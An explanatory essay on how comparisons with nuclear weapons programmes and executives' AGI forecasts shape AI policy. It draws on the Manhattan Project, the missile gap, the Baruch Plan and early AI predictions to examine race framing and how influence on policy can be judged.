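# How comparisons with weapons programmes and executives' AGI claims shape AI policy

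## What is being compared, and how influence on policy can be shown

In its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort of 1942 to 1946 that built the first atomic bombs. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security, and all 12 of its members voted for the report.

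Some politicians, officials and technology executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, the programmes that built them or the treaties that limit them. Each of these comparisons is a weapons analogy. Others use race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between states that one side wins by getting there first. Both are now common, and executives often add that human-level AI is close.

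Each such claim raises three separate questions: whether it was true, whether the speaker believed it, and whether a government acted differently because of it. The answers can differ widely, as they did for the wartime bomb. Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build one first. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the German effort was nowhere near a working weapon by the end of the war, but that nobody on the Allied side knew this and the fear drove the work.

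### The Manhattan Project

Fehner and Gosling (2012), in *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy, date the decision to begin a full-scale effort to build a bomb to 1942, after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge, under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. Nobody knew which process for making bomb material would work, so Groves funded several at once. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used three methods to separate the rare isotope uranium-235, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. Scientists at a laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons and detonated a plutonium device in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki about three weeks later.

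The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had cost $2.2 billion by the end of the war. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts that at between $30 billion and $50 billion today, depending on the method of conversion. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $20 billion in 1996 dollars, which is about 0.6 per cent of the roughly $3.3 trillion it gives for the whole American war effort. These sums are small compared with current spending on AI. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, according to Kyle Chan, a China specialist cited in the news site Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

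The project still stands out for how the government ran it. It was so secret that most Americans learned of it only after the bombs fell, even though its workforce was comparable to the car industry's. It had a single technical goal that was easy to check, and Martin and Halina observe that after Trinity everyone on the project knew they had succeeded. The state was in control throughout. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 moved the whole complex from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which kept the government monopoly. The commissioners of 2024 borrowed the project's name but not the monopoly, since they wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with private AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

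### AGI, superintelligence and races

AGI has no equivalent of the Trinity test, partly because people define the term differently. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require it to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, and count a score of 100 per cent as AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set a higher standard, requiring AGI to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects his definition and several others as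 inconsistent, on the ground that human cognition is not general.

The Commission's definition is the most demanding of these. It covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That second requirement is close to what most writers call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. A machine that only matched a well-educated adult would therefore meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI but fall well short of the Commission's.

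These definitions matter because a forecast of AGI is unclear unless AGI is clearly defined. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Some of this disagreement must come from differing definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that their measure concerns human-level AI and does not directly predict automation. An executive could therefore truthfully announce AGI by that measure, and a finance minister could hear it as a promise about jobs and growth.

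"Race" is used just as loosely. In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to one another. A technology race is a contest between states or companies to develop or adopt any technology first. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that people use across the whole economy, whereas a missile has a single use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 studies, finds that most scholars avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race for this reason, though they accept that military uses of AI could produce one.

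Speakers who agree that there is a race often disagree about what would count as winning. Some say the winner will be the first to reach AGI, because that would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Others define winning by market share. David Sacks, as the Trump White House's AI adviser, described winning as a situation in which "the world runs on the American technology stack".

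Race claims can also become true after someone makes them. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they warn that American efforts to get there first could provoke it to race. Contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection, covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, think the race framing is powerful more because it is self-fulfilling than because it is accurate. Checking such a claim therefore means looking at conditions when it was made, since a race in 2026 does not show that a speaker who announced one in 2017 was right.

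### Three uses of the weapons analogy

People use the nuclear comparison to call for mobilisation, to warn of catastrophe or to propose similar institutions. The Commission used it to call for mobilisation, as did the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites his remark, along with examples of the comparison as a warning, such as a public statement on extinction risk from AI that names nuclear war as a danger of the same order. In 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an oversight body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

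These uses support different policies. A mobiliser treats the bomb as something to get before the enemy does, while someone issuing a warning treats it as a hazard that nobody should rush towards. Altman has used the comparison in both ways. According to a *New Yorker* account retold by Transformer, he warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. Six years later he was recommending inspectors. He may have changed his mind, or held both views at once. Either way, a listener can tell very little about which policy a speaker wants from the fact that the speaker compares AI with the bomb.

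Race framing can also support opposing policies. Biden officials cited competition with China as a reason to keep advanced chips from the country, while Trump officials cited it as a reason to sell American chips abroad and remove rules at home. Much of this difference comes from the disagreement over what counts as winning. Selling chips to a rival is reckless if the first AGI decides the race, but if market share decides it, the reckless choice is refusing to sell. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents the use of this framing to justify deregulation, including Senator Ted Cruz's argument that the United States should "outrace" China in innovation and not burden developers with European-style rules.

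### Executives as witnesses

The head of a leading AI company sees unreleased models, internal test results and spending plans that outsiders do not, so their forecasts are worth hearing even when they sound extravagant. The same person also decides what to release, a power that Gibbons compares with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

Executives gain or lose depending on what governments believe. The AI Now Institute, in *AI Arms Race 2.0*, calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it brings them state patronage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that many prominent promoters of race rhetoric stand to gain from investment and looser regulation. Scale AI, which supplies data and software for AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. As its chief executive, Alexandr Wang told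 a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Mark Zuckerberg had regulation at stake in 2018, when he testified to senators after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He told them that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

A financial interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't show whether the person making it is sincere. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided. Each position suits the company's interests, and both sides may mean what they say. An investment can even be evidence of belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay in 2024 arguing that the free world's survival depended on beating China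 to AGI. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He profits if others come to share his view but, unlike most forecasters, also loses money if he is wrong.

The people who report on this have interests of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded research groups that helped shape Biden's chip policy. One intelligence official concluded that Altman's 2017 story "was just being used as a sales pitch". That testimony is useful, but officials have their own reasons to present themselves as people who weren't fooled.

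### Four tests for influence

Political scientists have struggled with this sort of evidence for decades. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, uses a standard definition of influence: a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Applied to a public claim, it means that the government would have acted differently had nobody made the claim. Nobody can rerun history to find out, so the case has to rest on four tests:

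- Timing: the claim came before the decision.
- Reception: the decision-maker cited the claim, or a record shows that he or she heard it.
- Rival causes: nothing else explains the decision as well.
- Fit: the details of the policy match the details of the claim.

Timing, fit and reception are not equally strong evidence. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, grades evidence by what passing or failing a test would show. Timing is what he calls a hoop test, which can rule an explanation out but cannot confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms an explanation, while failing one only weakens it. Fit can come close to a smoking gun if the matching detail is odd enough, such as an unusual threshold that appears in a company's letter, then in a government order, and nowhere else. A loose match, such as a company asking for more AI spending and a government spending more on AI,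 is only weak evidence, which Collier calls a straw in the wind. Reception is usually stronger than a loose match but weaker than a smoking gun, since officials also quote convenient claims to justify what they had already decided.

Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt is a good case for testing these criteria. In August 1939 Einstein warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, noted German interest, and asked for government support of uranium research. Fehner and Gosling record that Roosevelt and his advisers reacted cautiously and provided limited funding for research on isotope separation and chain reactions. The evidence that the letter influenced that small decision is good on timing, reception and fit, and their account offers no obvious rival explanation. The evidence that it led to the full-scale programme of 1942 is much weaker. By then three years had passed,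 researchers at Berkeley had discovered plutonium, which opened a second route to a bomb, and the United States had entered the war. People who say that Einstein's letter started the Manhattan Project are treating two decisions as one. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, where a single speech or essay may get the credit for a policy that took years and involved many people.

Collier adds in a 2019 note that rival causes do not always exclude one another. A president might restrict chip exports because of both forecasts about AGI and worries about China's army. It then makes sense to ask how much the forecasts added, though the answer will often be rough.

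Dür lists several ways the tests can miss real influence. A group may shape the agenda before any visible decision, or may prevent a worse outcome and so appear to have achieved nothing. It may also influence who gets appointed. Michael Kratsios went from Scale AI to a senior technology post under Trump, and an official who already holds a view on taking office leaves no record of hearing it from a lobbyist. Private meetings also leave gaps in the evidence, and Dür warns researchers not to treat a lack of proof as proof that no influence occurred. Interviews can fill some of these gaps, but they are unreliable because lobbyists tend to exaggerate their impact to impress their members, and decision-makers tend to deny that anyone influenced them.

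### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A historical case can show that a mechanism is possible, for example that a mistaken fear can sustain a huge programme, but not how often it happens. Hatz reports that researchers who work on the nuclear precedent warn that there are no direct counterfactuals, the surviving record may be biased, and the sample is often a single event.

Documentary tracing follows a claim through dated records, meetings and disclosed sources. It is the best way to establish the claim's timing and reception. Because it is slow, researchers can study only a few decisions this way, and they tend to choose controversial ones. Dür thinks this bias is so serious that even pooling many such studies would not yield convincing generalisations.

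Scoring a forecast means comparing a dated prediction with what happened. This can show whether the prediction was correct, but not whether the executive who made it was sincere or whether it affected any government. It works only if the forecaster said what would count as success, and many AGI predictions don't include this.

Surveys record what people believe at a given moment but are poor at showing why, because respondents who have heard executives talk about AGI have also used chatbots and read about layoffs. Surveys that ask lobbyists or experts who has influence measure reputation rather than influence itself.

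Framing experiments test cause directly. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, such as one describing a race with China and another describing a shared danger, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the messages. The result holds for those messages and those readers, who are usually members of the public answering within minutes of a single reading. Ministers and senators seldom take part, so a researcher who finds a shift in public opinion still needs documents to connect it with a policy decision.

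## The German bomb, the missile gap and the Baruch Plan

Americans rushed to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War and missiles in the late 1950s because they wrongly believed that a dangerous enemy was ahead of them. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, bases a warning about AI on these two cases. It uses the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming", which means a military build-up poorly matched to the threat a state faces. Guesses about a rival also shaped American policy during the failed attempt in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, but that time Americans underestimated the rival.

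### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was well founded at first. Otto Hahn, a German chemist, discovered in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. Werner Heisenberg, one of the leading physicists of the age, had stayed in Germany. Many of those who raised the alarm in Britain and America, including Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, were émigrés of Jewish descent, and Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, thinks this did much to sharpen their fear. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April 1939, and the German war office began a secret project straight afterwards. Germany had a programme with moderate political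 support a year before Britain did.

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had tried to stop the knowledge from spreading. He thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, told few people, and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. When news of fission broke in January 1939, he meant to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about chain reactions, but a cold delayed him. Within about a week, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of the idea independently. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish yet, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in *Nature* in March and April. Their second article showed that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. The secret German meeting took place a week later.

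Szilard later succeeded in persuading Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor, and he stopped another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and never found the mistake. They had to rely on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard's secrecy may not explain why the Germans never corrected their mistake, since Soviet physicists published the right answer about graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940 and nobody in Germany seems to have noticed. In the study of Szilard that Hatz reviews, Katja Grace judged his efforts a limited or ambiguous success at best.

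Szilard also wanted to get an American programme started, which led to Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939. The committee that followed was badly run. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three, after General Groves took over in September 1942. The increase followed a British report of July 1941, in which a scientific panel called the MAUD Committee concluded that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235. An estimate of 1939 had put it at tons. The panel also estimated that a plant able to produce ten bombs a year would cost $20 million; the American uranium plants cost over forty times that. Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, filed his copy of the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme,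 flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and told Ernest Lawrence about the findings. Lawrence pressed the case in Washington, and Roosevelt approved an expanded programme in October 1941. Fear of Germany also motivated the British work, so it contributed to the American decision, but only once a technical finding had made a bomb look practical.

Germany, by contrast, was cutting back. In December 1941, with the war in the east going badly, the army's weapons office had to concentrate on projects that would yield results within about nine months, and it gave up its uranium work. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the physicists in June 1942. Heisenberg was sceptical, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, and Speer was told that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war.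 Gottstein recounts that Speer instead offered to support a small reactor project as a possible source of electricity. Germany never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Belfield and Ruhl write that Hitler decided against a sprint for the bomb, but this probably overstates his role. Speer was reluctant to raise the subject with him without clear results, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and Hitler understood the bomb so poorly that he once suggested it would throw a man off his horse two miles away.

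German physicists knew more than this outcome suggests. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) presents a talk from February 1942 in which Heisenberg explained to senior officials the basics of obtaining material for a bomb. But he and his colleagues badly misjudged the competition. Ten German physicists were in British custody at Farm Hall, a manor, when they heard about Hiroshima. *Bomb Apologetics*, in Physics Today, describes their astonishment, since they had believed themselves far ahead of the Allies, and the self-serving story they then put together about keeping the bomb from Hitler. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, writes of their need to justify having worked on such weapons for the Nazi state, which is a reason to be wary of what they later said about their motives. During the war, though, people on both sides thought the Germans were ahead.

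Germany dropped out of the race for the bomb just as the American programme became large, and the Allies took more than two years to find out. Preston (2017) says analysts had to piece together fragments from many sources. Ord is surprised that the Allies spied so little on the programme they feared most, given how much effort they put into sabotaging the Norwegian plant. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Groves eventually ordered the Alsos Mission, which sent a team into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. By late November 1944 its members knew that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb.

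Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on learning that there was no German programme to deter. A colleague told him in the autumn of 1944, and he resigned. Officials threatened him with deportation if he told the others why. Stopping the project by then would have meant abandoning a large investment, since Ord puts half of its total cost in 1944 alone. The United States was also still at war with Japan, and the main argument for using the bomb there was that it would avoid an invasion, which many expected to kill far more people. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, gave Szilard a worse reason, that Congress would ask what it had got for two billion dollars.

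The programme's worst harm was the loss of life. The Hiroshima bomb had killed about 140,000 people within five months, and deaths at Nagasaki were about 60 per cent of those at Hiroshima. Belfield and Ruhl stress that the American sprint also did harm by bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner and giving Soviet spies something to steal.

They also say, without giving a source, that Einstein and Szilard later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives. Einstein reportedly said something similar. The chemist Linus Pauling noted in his diary in 1954 that Einstein had called signing the letter a great mistake, though one that the German danger partly justified. Szilard's best-known protest was against using the bomb. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it before Japan had had a chance to surrender on terms it fully understood. He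 had misgivings earlier too, and told Fermi after the first chain reaction in 1942 that the day would go down as a black one for mankind. He did not say in either case that he should never have begun, and the claim about him is best not repeated without a source.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials and analysts believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. A big enough lead would have let the Soviet Union destroy most American bombers on the ground, or blackmail the United States by threatening to. People called the supposed shortfall the missile gap.

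Some of the evidence was solid. The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October, while American missile tests failed that year. In November the Gaither Report, by a panel of government advisers, warned of a missile gap. But estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union would build were guesswork, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged high ones by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The Air Force and the CIA forecast several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands in the 1960s.

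Many of the analysts almost certainly believed in the missile gap. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young economist at the RAND Corporation, read the secret forecasts in 1958 and worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. He recalls in his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, that he and a young colleague didn't join RAND's generous pension scheme because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. It is less clear whether John F. Kennedy, who campaigned for president on the gap in 1960, believed in it or just found it a useful way to attack the Republicans.

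The Army and the Navy correctly thought the forecasts were too high, but officials sidelined their dissent. The two services also had a motive, since more money for Air Force missiles probably meant less for them. A decade earlier, estimates of when the Soviet Union would get its first atomic bomb had split along similar lines. Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Air Force, whose aircraft would carry American atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb early, while the Navy, perhaps afraid of becoming obsolete, expected it late.

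The United States rushed to build ICBMs of its own. Then in 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all unprotected and at one site, Plesetsk. The United States had about forty. Ellsberg concluded that Khrushchev had chosen not to build many more missiles, although the Soviet Union could have done so in the years since its first test, the only years when a disarming first strike might have worked. Officials classified the estimate above Top Secret, but in a speech that October a Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, let the Soviet government know that Washington was aware of its bluff.

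The build-up went on anyway. Robinson (2024) writes in *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* that Kennedy was surprised to discover in office that America was ahead, and carried out his planned expansion as a hedge against any future imbalance. This is a problem for Belfield and Ruhl's view that better intelligence could have delayed the missiles, since Kennedy kept building after better intelligence arrived in 1961. Perhaps the fear had created budgets and promises that outlasted it, or perhaps his government wanted the missiles for other reasons. Either way, the missile gap explains the start of the sprint much better than the number of missiles the United States ended up with.

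Belfield and Ruhl argue that by hastening the arrival of ICBMs, the sprint helped create a world in which a president still has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Khrushchev's bluff also backfired, since it helped provoke an American force ten times the size of his own. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the AI race between the superpowers with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and uses the comparison to argue for arms control. Any such comparison should take into account that the Soviet Union was mostly bluffing for several of those years.

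### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, many Americans expected any future major war to be an atomic one that would destroy cities and kill millions. Officials thought it would be years before another country got the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that nobody in the government, including Truman, had a clear idea of how many atomic bombs the country had. One war plan from January 1946 assumed 196, when the real number was about seven. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that would give the Soviet Union the bomb if it leaked, although scientists repeatedly explained that the basic physics was already public. Groves had a better reason to expect a long delay, because a trust he controlled held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium.

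In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to draft a policy on international control. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal with Oppenheimer as their physicist, produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report that March. They thought inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, so they proposed a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all uranium mines and refineries and carry out every activity that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still run nuclear power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope to make it useless for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in stages, and would not stop making bombs until the authority existed.

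People pointed out weaknesses in the plan at the time. Groves and several scientists said, correctly, that denaturing was impractical. The consultants didn't say whether the authority would destroy the existing bombs or keep them. They also left out penalties for cheating because they didn't want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. According to an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement under the plan relied on transparency and cooperation.

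Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed the plan. Under his version, violators would face swift and certain punishment, which no country could block with its Security Council veto. Private industry would handle mining and refining, and a survey of Soviet resources would take place before the United States disclosed anything. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls enforcement his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on the survey, which they see as a hidden American veto because the United States could have learned what resources the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn.

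Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a ban on atomic weapons instead. States would destroy their bombs within three months, each country's own laws would set the penalties, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. That December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it was never adopted.

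One explanation for the Soviet refusal is that the terms were unfair. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before he decided whether to continue. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, denounced the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues reached much the same view in 2025.

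But Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, seven months before the Acheson-Lilienthal report and ten before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's terms can't have caused it. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, examines cables between Stalin and Molotov from late 1946. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with inspection bodies, but Holloway doubts this meant a deal was possible. A scientific adviser had just warned Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification, and Holloway thinks it made sense for Stalin to criticise the American plan while offering a coherent alternative, whether or not he wanted an agreement. In October a Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its own policies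 without outside control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, though a memory that old is weak evidence compared with the date of the crash programme.

American support was weak too. Many officials wanted to keep the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Even sincere negotiators would have struggled with inspection, because any scheme open enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes, and doubt that better policy-making would have helped. They think only drastic changes, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, might have made a difference. They warn, however, that historians know much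 less about the Soviet side. On the evidence available, Baruch's changes made it easier for the Soviet Union to justify refusing, but it would probably have refused anyway.

It's hard to say what harm the Baruch Plan's failure did if the plan could not have succeeded. The number of nuclear bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The episode still appeals to people who want an international agency for AI, because influential officials in a country with a monopoly on a powerful weapon seriously considered giving it up.

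### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than almost any American had predicted. Gordin has collected the forecasts:

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About six years | 1951 |
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret | 1960 to 1965 |
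| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps two years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | At least four years | 1952, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | Mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Vandenberg was the only one of these to guess too early a date, and within six months he had moved to a limit of five years. "Five years" was a popular answer throughout, and people who gave it in 1945 were still giving it in 1947 and 1949, often without saying whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile.

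The people with the most secret information tended to make the least accurate predictions. Groves knew how much industry a bomb required and how little uranium was left for anyone else, and both problems did slow the Soviet programme. But Gordin argues that he failed to allow for Stalin's power to make an impoverished country put the bomb first and to strip factories from Eastern Europe to build it.

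The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb got worse with time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them from a range of 1950 to 1953, given in October 1946, to a most probable date of mid-1953, which analysts repeated five days before the first Soviet test. They had assumed that the Soviet programme would follow the American timetable and that a shortage of good uranium ore would slow it. Yet in January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, eastern Germany, reported that 30 tons of very pure calcium, used to extract uranium metal from ore, were being shipped to the Soviet Union each month. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The shipments implied that Soviet plants could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts relied instead on pre-war geological surveys, which didn't include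 deposits the Soviet Union was already mining in the Urals.

According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, denied a few weeks after the test that the agency had been taken by surprise, arguing that it had been off by only a few months. But the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950, about ten months after the test, as the earliest date on which a Soviet bomb was even "remotely possible".

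Spies account for some of the speed. Ord cites estimates that they saved the Soviet programme one to two years, and finds that key ideas leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. A Soviet agent in London passed on a summary of the July 1941 MAUD report that September. Plutonium took longer to leak. American chemists isolated it in early 1941, and Soviet scientists learned of its value for a bomb in March 1943. The delay is nearly three years if measured from May 1940, when Americans first worked out on paper that plutonium should be usable, so the range depends on what counts as the breakthrough.

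Ord infers that a leading AI developer could not count on having spare time for safety work, even with security as good as Los Alamos had. He grants that the Soviet Union was unusually good at spying and had many sympathisers abroad to recruit. His figures also cover only ideas, and a country that has the idea of a bomb still has to build one. Scientific work made up only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, and the Soviet test came four years after the American one. American secrecy itself sometimes revealed information. In 1940, Soviet scientists noticed that well-known physicists had stopped publishing and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

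### How far the argument holds

Belfield and Ruhl accept that some races are justified, but they ask governments to collect good intelligence on a rival before joining one, because some of the most capable people of two generations raced when they didn't need to. They apply this reasoning to warnings of an "AI gap" with China, and cite the lead of the United States and its allies in chips, research and talent as evidence against such a gap.

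The German case supports their argument less than it first appears to. They concede that American scientists were surely right to press for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. The Manhattan Project was poorly matched to the real German threat from June 1942, but Allied leaders could not have known this until late 1944, so the mistake was to carry on after that. When Roosevelt approved the larger programme in October 1941, the German army still ran Germany's uranium project, so the fear of a German bomb was not yet out of date. Better intelligence might not have settled the matter either, because a spy at Speer's meeting could have reported that Germany had abandoned the bomb, but not that it would never resume work on one.

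The missile gap is a clearer case of suboptimal arming, because the Army and the Navy were disputing the forecasts during the build-up. American leaders had access to a better estimate but disregarded it.

Belfield and Ruhl chose both cases because the fear turned out to be mistaken, so the cases can't show how often such fears are mistaken. There are other examples of mistaken fears. In the mid-1950s the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers, partly because of forecasts of hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, when the Soviet Union had only about 30 of its new M-4s. In the 1970s Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Nixon had already shut down the American one. But the Soviet bomb came earlier than expected, and in 1964 American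 officials announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it happened. To work out how often such fears are mistaken, someone would have to check every serious warning about a rival's weapons, including the forgotten ones that proved correct.

Underestimating a rival also causes harm. American officials worried so little about an arms race in 1946 partly because they expected their nuclear monopoly to last a long time. When the Soviet test proved them wrong, the United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952.

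These histories give a reason to be careful with insiders' claims about rivals. Groves knew more than anyone about building an atomic bomb, but his estimate of when the Soviet Union would have one was among the least accurate. Ellsberg later said his security clearances had misled him by giving him access to secret forecasts that were wrong. Likewise, the head of an AI company knows their own programme well but may not know how far a rival has got.

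Rivals may also lie about their progress in AI. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake and that other countries could spend heavily trying to match capabilities nobody has. Khrushchev misled the United States about Soviet missiles for about four years, even though satellites can photograph missiles.

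## Early predictions of thinking machines and the state programmes of the 1980s

In the past, governments have spent heavily on AI because a rival seemed about to develop it first. In the autumn of 1981 Japan unveiled a national project to build a new kind of intelligent computer, and by the end of 1983 the United States and Britain had large programmes of their own. By then, leading researchers had been predicting thinking machines for about 25 years, and the field had already lost some funding because predictions had not come true.

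### Human-level machines by 1985

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 lecture that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". In the same passage, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), they expected such machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". They also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

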